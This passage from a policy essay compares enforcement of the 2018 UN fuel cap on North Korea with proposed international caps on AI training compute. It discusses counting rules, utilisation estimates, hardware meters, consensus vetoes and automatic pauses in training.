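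The Commission counts every operation as one, regardless of its number of bits. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses either the total number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. If the equivalent is based on the number of bits, as in their measure of chip capacity, both rules give the same total for 8-bit training, but the draft counts a 32-bit operation as two. A third possible rule, counting only 16-bit equivalents, would halve the total for 8-bit training. The choice of rule can therefore change a total by a factor of two, whereas the gap between residual fuel oil and petrol in the oil case was only about a third.

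The parties would also have to decide which work counts as training, which is a larger source of disagreement than precision. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, even if the developer later discards the data. It leaves out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose knowledge the developer transfers to a smaller one.

Compute is even harder to count for a model made by combining others. Erben and colleagues ask whether ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each, then combined into one, should count as 10²⁶. They recommend counting only the largest component, 10²⁵, though they admit that developers could exploit this to hide compute. The Commission's guidelines seem to call for adding the components together, which would give 10²⁶. This tenfold difference is far larger than any that could arise from converting between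 barrels and tons.

The MIRI draft leaves room for a dispute like the one over the words "aggregate amount" in Resolution 2397. Its limits apply to a "training run", but neither the definition nor the article on training makes clear whether compute from successive runs on the same model is added together. A developer could argue that several runs, each just below the limit, were all lawful. Inspectors could refuse to approve the later runs, but their refusal would be easier to defend if the text were clear on this point.

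Unlike a barrel of oil, a unit of compute also becomes more useful over time. Scher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve after two years what had previously taken 9 × 10²⁴. Even if compute were counted perfectly, a cap on it alone could still permit steadily more capable models, so they also want to restrict research on training methods.

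### How hard the chips worked

In July 2018 the United States knew the capacity of each tanker but had to assume how full it was. An outsider estimating how much computation a data centre has done has a similar problem. The number and type of chips set the maximum, but training achieves only a fraction of it, called utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data or for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent for most language models.

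The European Commission's formula for training compute multiplies the number of chips by the time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the utilisation. Suppose the cap is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a developer runs 10,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the 16-bit figure for Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. At full speed, the chips would perform about 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations.

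| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 51% |
| 30 per cent | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 77% |
| 39 per cent | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 100% |
| 45 per cent | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 115% |
| 60 per cent | 4.6 × 10²⁵ | 154% |

The same chips running for the same 90 days could be well under the cap or well over it, depending on their average utilisation. An inspector who knew only the size of the cluster and the dates would be in roughly the same position as the Committee in July 2018. The inspector would be worse off in one respect, because some of the errors in estimating cargoes would cancel out across 89 tanker calls, whereas a wrong guess about a single training run's average utilisation would affect the whole total.

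An estimate within the Commission's permitted error of 30 per cent would not settle this example. If a developer reports 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be as high as the cap of 3.0 × 10²⁵. If it reports about 4.3 × 10²⁵, the true figure could still be as low as the cap. Any estimate between those two figures is compatible with both compliance and breach, and they correspond to utilisation of 30 and 56 per cent, which spans most of the normal range. The margin is reasonable for letting companies report before training is complete, but it is too wide for deciding close cases under a ban.

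A developer can usually estimate its training compute much more accurately than an outside observer can, because compute is expensive and large companies keep careful records of it. For many language models, the total can also be estimated as roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, the small pieces of text on which the model trains. If the model in the example had 400 billion parameters, 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would imply about 9.6 trillion tokens, and 3.5 × 10²⁵ would imply about 14.4 trillion. An inspector with access to the training data could distinguish between these two token counts.

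Even then, a small dispute over method could matter. Erben and colleagues estimated the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with a simple formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a more detailed one. They rightly call the difference small, but under a cap of 4 × 10²⁵ the choice of formula would have decided whether the model was lawful. They also report that chip-based and model-based methods can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses.

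Comparing the two results also has limited value against a developer determined to cheat. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a discrepancy of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but they acknowledge that the comparison cannot detect fraud if the developer supplies false figures for both. Direct checks would need access to the hardware.

### Training that nobody declares

The Committee could at least see tankers unloading at Nampo, but a data centre looks much the same from above whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats finding the chips and checking that known chips are not being used for a large training run as separate tasks. The United States did a weak version of each when it counted tankers, first locating the ships and then inferring what they were doing.

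Finding the chips should be the easier task, because few companies make them and large clusters use a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues would require governments to move every cluster with more than the capacity of 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days, and to update a register of these clusters every 90 days. A cluster at that limit cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations at full 16-bit speed, or considerably longer in practice. To match the 10,000 chips in the example, a cheat would have to coordinate 625 such clusters undetected.

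This approach makes any large undeclared cluster a violation in itself, so enforcement does not depend on knowing how heavily hidden chips are used. Paragraph 5 of Resolution 2397 similarly made every unreported fuel delivery unlawful, but the Council had no register of the tankers and no inspectors at the ports.

Compute could also be metered at its source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines how analogue sensors on chips could account for compute. A reliable meter would replace the assumed utilisation with a measured one, much as a gauge on Nampo's underwater pipeline would have replaced the assumed fill rate. Nobody could have installed that gauge without North Korea's consent, but parties to a compute agreement could accept meters as a condition of owning the chips.

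For now this advantage is partly theoretical. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology for complete hardware-based verification was not yet available. Because they expect that chip owners could get round today's remote monitoring, Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off until the technology matured. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools can check compliance without exposing state or company secrets. A meter would also miss any chips that never entered the register, so it would have to be paired with a way to find them.

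### When the accused has a vote

The other main difference makes a compute cap harder to enforce. In 2018 North Korea's suppliers could block a finding, but North Korea could not. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both be subject to the cap and would at first be the only members of the Executive Council, which takes "proactive" decisions by consensus. The draft does not define "proactive", but if the term includes finding a violation, either country could block a finding against itself.

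The draft requires the Council's consensus for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. A country could therefore veto the inspection that would produce the evidence, then argue that there was too little evidence for a finding. Russia did something like this in 2018, when it asked for an investigation by the Panel while holding up the Panel's report.

Scher and colleagues' proposal reduces the danger by requiring written approval from both US and Chinese inspectors before any training run above 10²² FLOP begins. An objection from either country therefore stops declared training, whereas a hold in the Committee stops enforcement. The EU similarly requires a national authority to approve each fuel sale to North Korea in advance.

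The draft also lets both countries run their own verification and gives them all the information that the technical body collects. If there is "credible evidence" of prohibited activity, a state may take "Protective Actions" without a prior finding by the Council. These include cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes. A deadlock might therefore lead to force, whereas the deadlock over fuel led mostly to separate national sanctions. States would have a strong reason to avoid that outcome, but the possibility makes an unclear counting rule more dangerous than it was in the oil case.

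Enforcers would also have little time. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, a size xAI reached in 2024, would pass the hypothetical cap in about nine days at 40 per cent utilisation. The Committee's six-month hold would be useless in such a case. The MIRI draft gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. Even that is too slow for the draft's own cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 chips would pass in about three days at the same utilisation. Prior approval therefore matters more than the complaints procedure.

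The European Commission avoids the consensus problem because it regulates AI developers, which have no vote on its decisions. It can demand information, order a model's withdrawal from the market and, from 2 August 2026, impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But its power depends on the EU's authority over its own market, and no comparable body has authority over both the United States and China.

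### A formula in the text

The Committee agreed on conversion rates in 2021 but has still not declared a breach, which suggests that the lack of a formula was not the decisive obstacle. A formula would help more with a compute cap, because there is more to disagree about. The parties could agree in advance how to count different precisions, combined models and successive runs. Where records are unclear, the formula could assume the higher count, which would give developers a reason to keep clearer ones. Erben and colleagues recommend such an assumption when a chip handles work at several precisions, with regulators using the peak speed for the smallest number format even though it may overstate the total.

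A detailed formula can also go out of date. The European Commission considers it unfeasible to list everything that should count, because training methods change quickly. If changing the formula requires consensus, a country that benefits from an outdated rule can block the update. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the technical body make urgent changes to the limits, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them. A cheating country would only have to wait out the 30 days or persuade one Council member to refuse approval.

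### A standard of proof

In 2018 no rule set how much evidence the Committee needed to declare a breach. If the Council had required only that a breach be more likely than not, the American case of September 2018 would probably have been sufficient, and the July case might have been. Neither case would have come close to meeting a requirement for proof of each cargo.

The compute proposals leave much of this open. The MIRI draft does not define "credible evidence", and the Commission's 30 per cent describes how accurate an estimate must be, not how certain a regulator must be before punishing someone. In the example, a rule that declared a breach only when the whole margin lay above the cap would let a developer report up to 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 43 per cent over the cap.

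One solution is to spare the developer punishment while a breach is in doubt, but still make it pause training. It would have to pause once the top of the margin reached the cap, at a reported 2.3 × 10²⁵ in the example, and could resume only if better measurements showed room left under the cap. The 95 per cent notice worked similarly, by stopping fuel deliveries before they reached the cap. But with a 30 per cent margin, developers would lose almost a quarter of their allowance, so they would have good reason to accept more accurate meters.

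A written standard would make a bad-faith refusal easier to recognise, but a member with a veto could still refuse by saying that the evidence fell short.

### A consequence that members must vote to stop

Under the remaining remedy, training or deliveries would stop after a specified event unless the members voted to let them continue, so a deadlock would halt them rather than allow them. In 2018 this would have mattered more than either of the other remedies, because Russia's hold would not have kept fuel sales going.

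An automatic halt to sales would also have created a new risk. If a complaint alone had been enough to trigger it, the United States could have stopped Russian and Chinese sales in July with an estimate whose lowest figure barely passed the cap, and could then have blocked any vote to resume them. The United States would have held the deciding veto instead of Russia and China. If a finding by the Panel had been required, sales would not have been halted that year, because the Panel said it lacked the evidence. An automatic consequence therefore needs a trigger that no single party controls and a standard of proof that the responsible body can realistically meet.

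The fuel cap had one automatic consequence, a notice at 95 per cent of the limit, but it depended on what suppliers chose to report. An automatic rule for compute would fail in the same way if it relied on developers' own reports. It would be stronger if it relied on meters or on inspectors already at the site.

Hardware could make the consequence of a breach hard to ignore. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes preventing training above a threshold through controls on the supply of chips or on the hardware itself. Scher and colleagues suggest chips that would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences, but only as an optional safeguard against withdrawal, and they leave it out of their draft agreement. Under the draft, the technical body can order a pause in training if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, but either Council member can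 veto its decisions. A version closer to the licence scheme would keep the pause in force until both members agreed to lift it.

Automatic pauses are also easier to justify for compute than for fuel. A developer can save a partly trained model and continue later, so it would lose time and money in a mistaken pause, whereas North Korea might never have recovered the fuel it lost to a mistaken halt. Waiting too long is also worse for compute, because a finished model can be copied, and confiscating the chips would not remove the copies.

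Getting governments to agree would be the hardest part. Russia and China voted for the fuel cap knowing that the Committee could not act on it without their consent, and they might not have accepted a text that stopped their sales without that consent. The United States and China would have even more at stake in a limit on their own AI industries. They might accept a short automatic pause, triggered by a meter reading and subject to a quick independent review, but neither the oil case nor the proposals provide evidence that they would.
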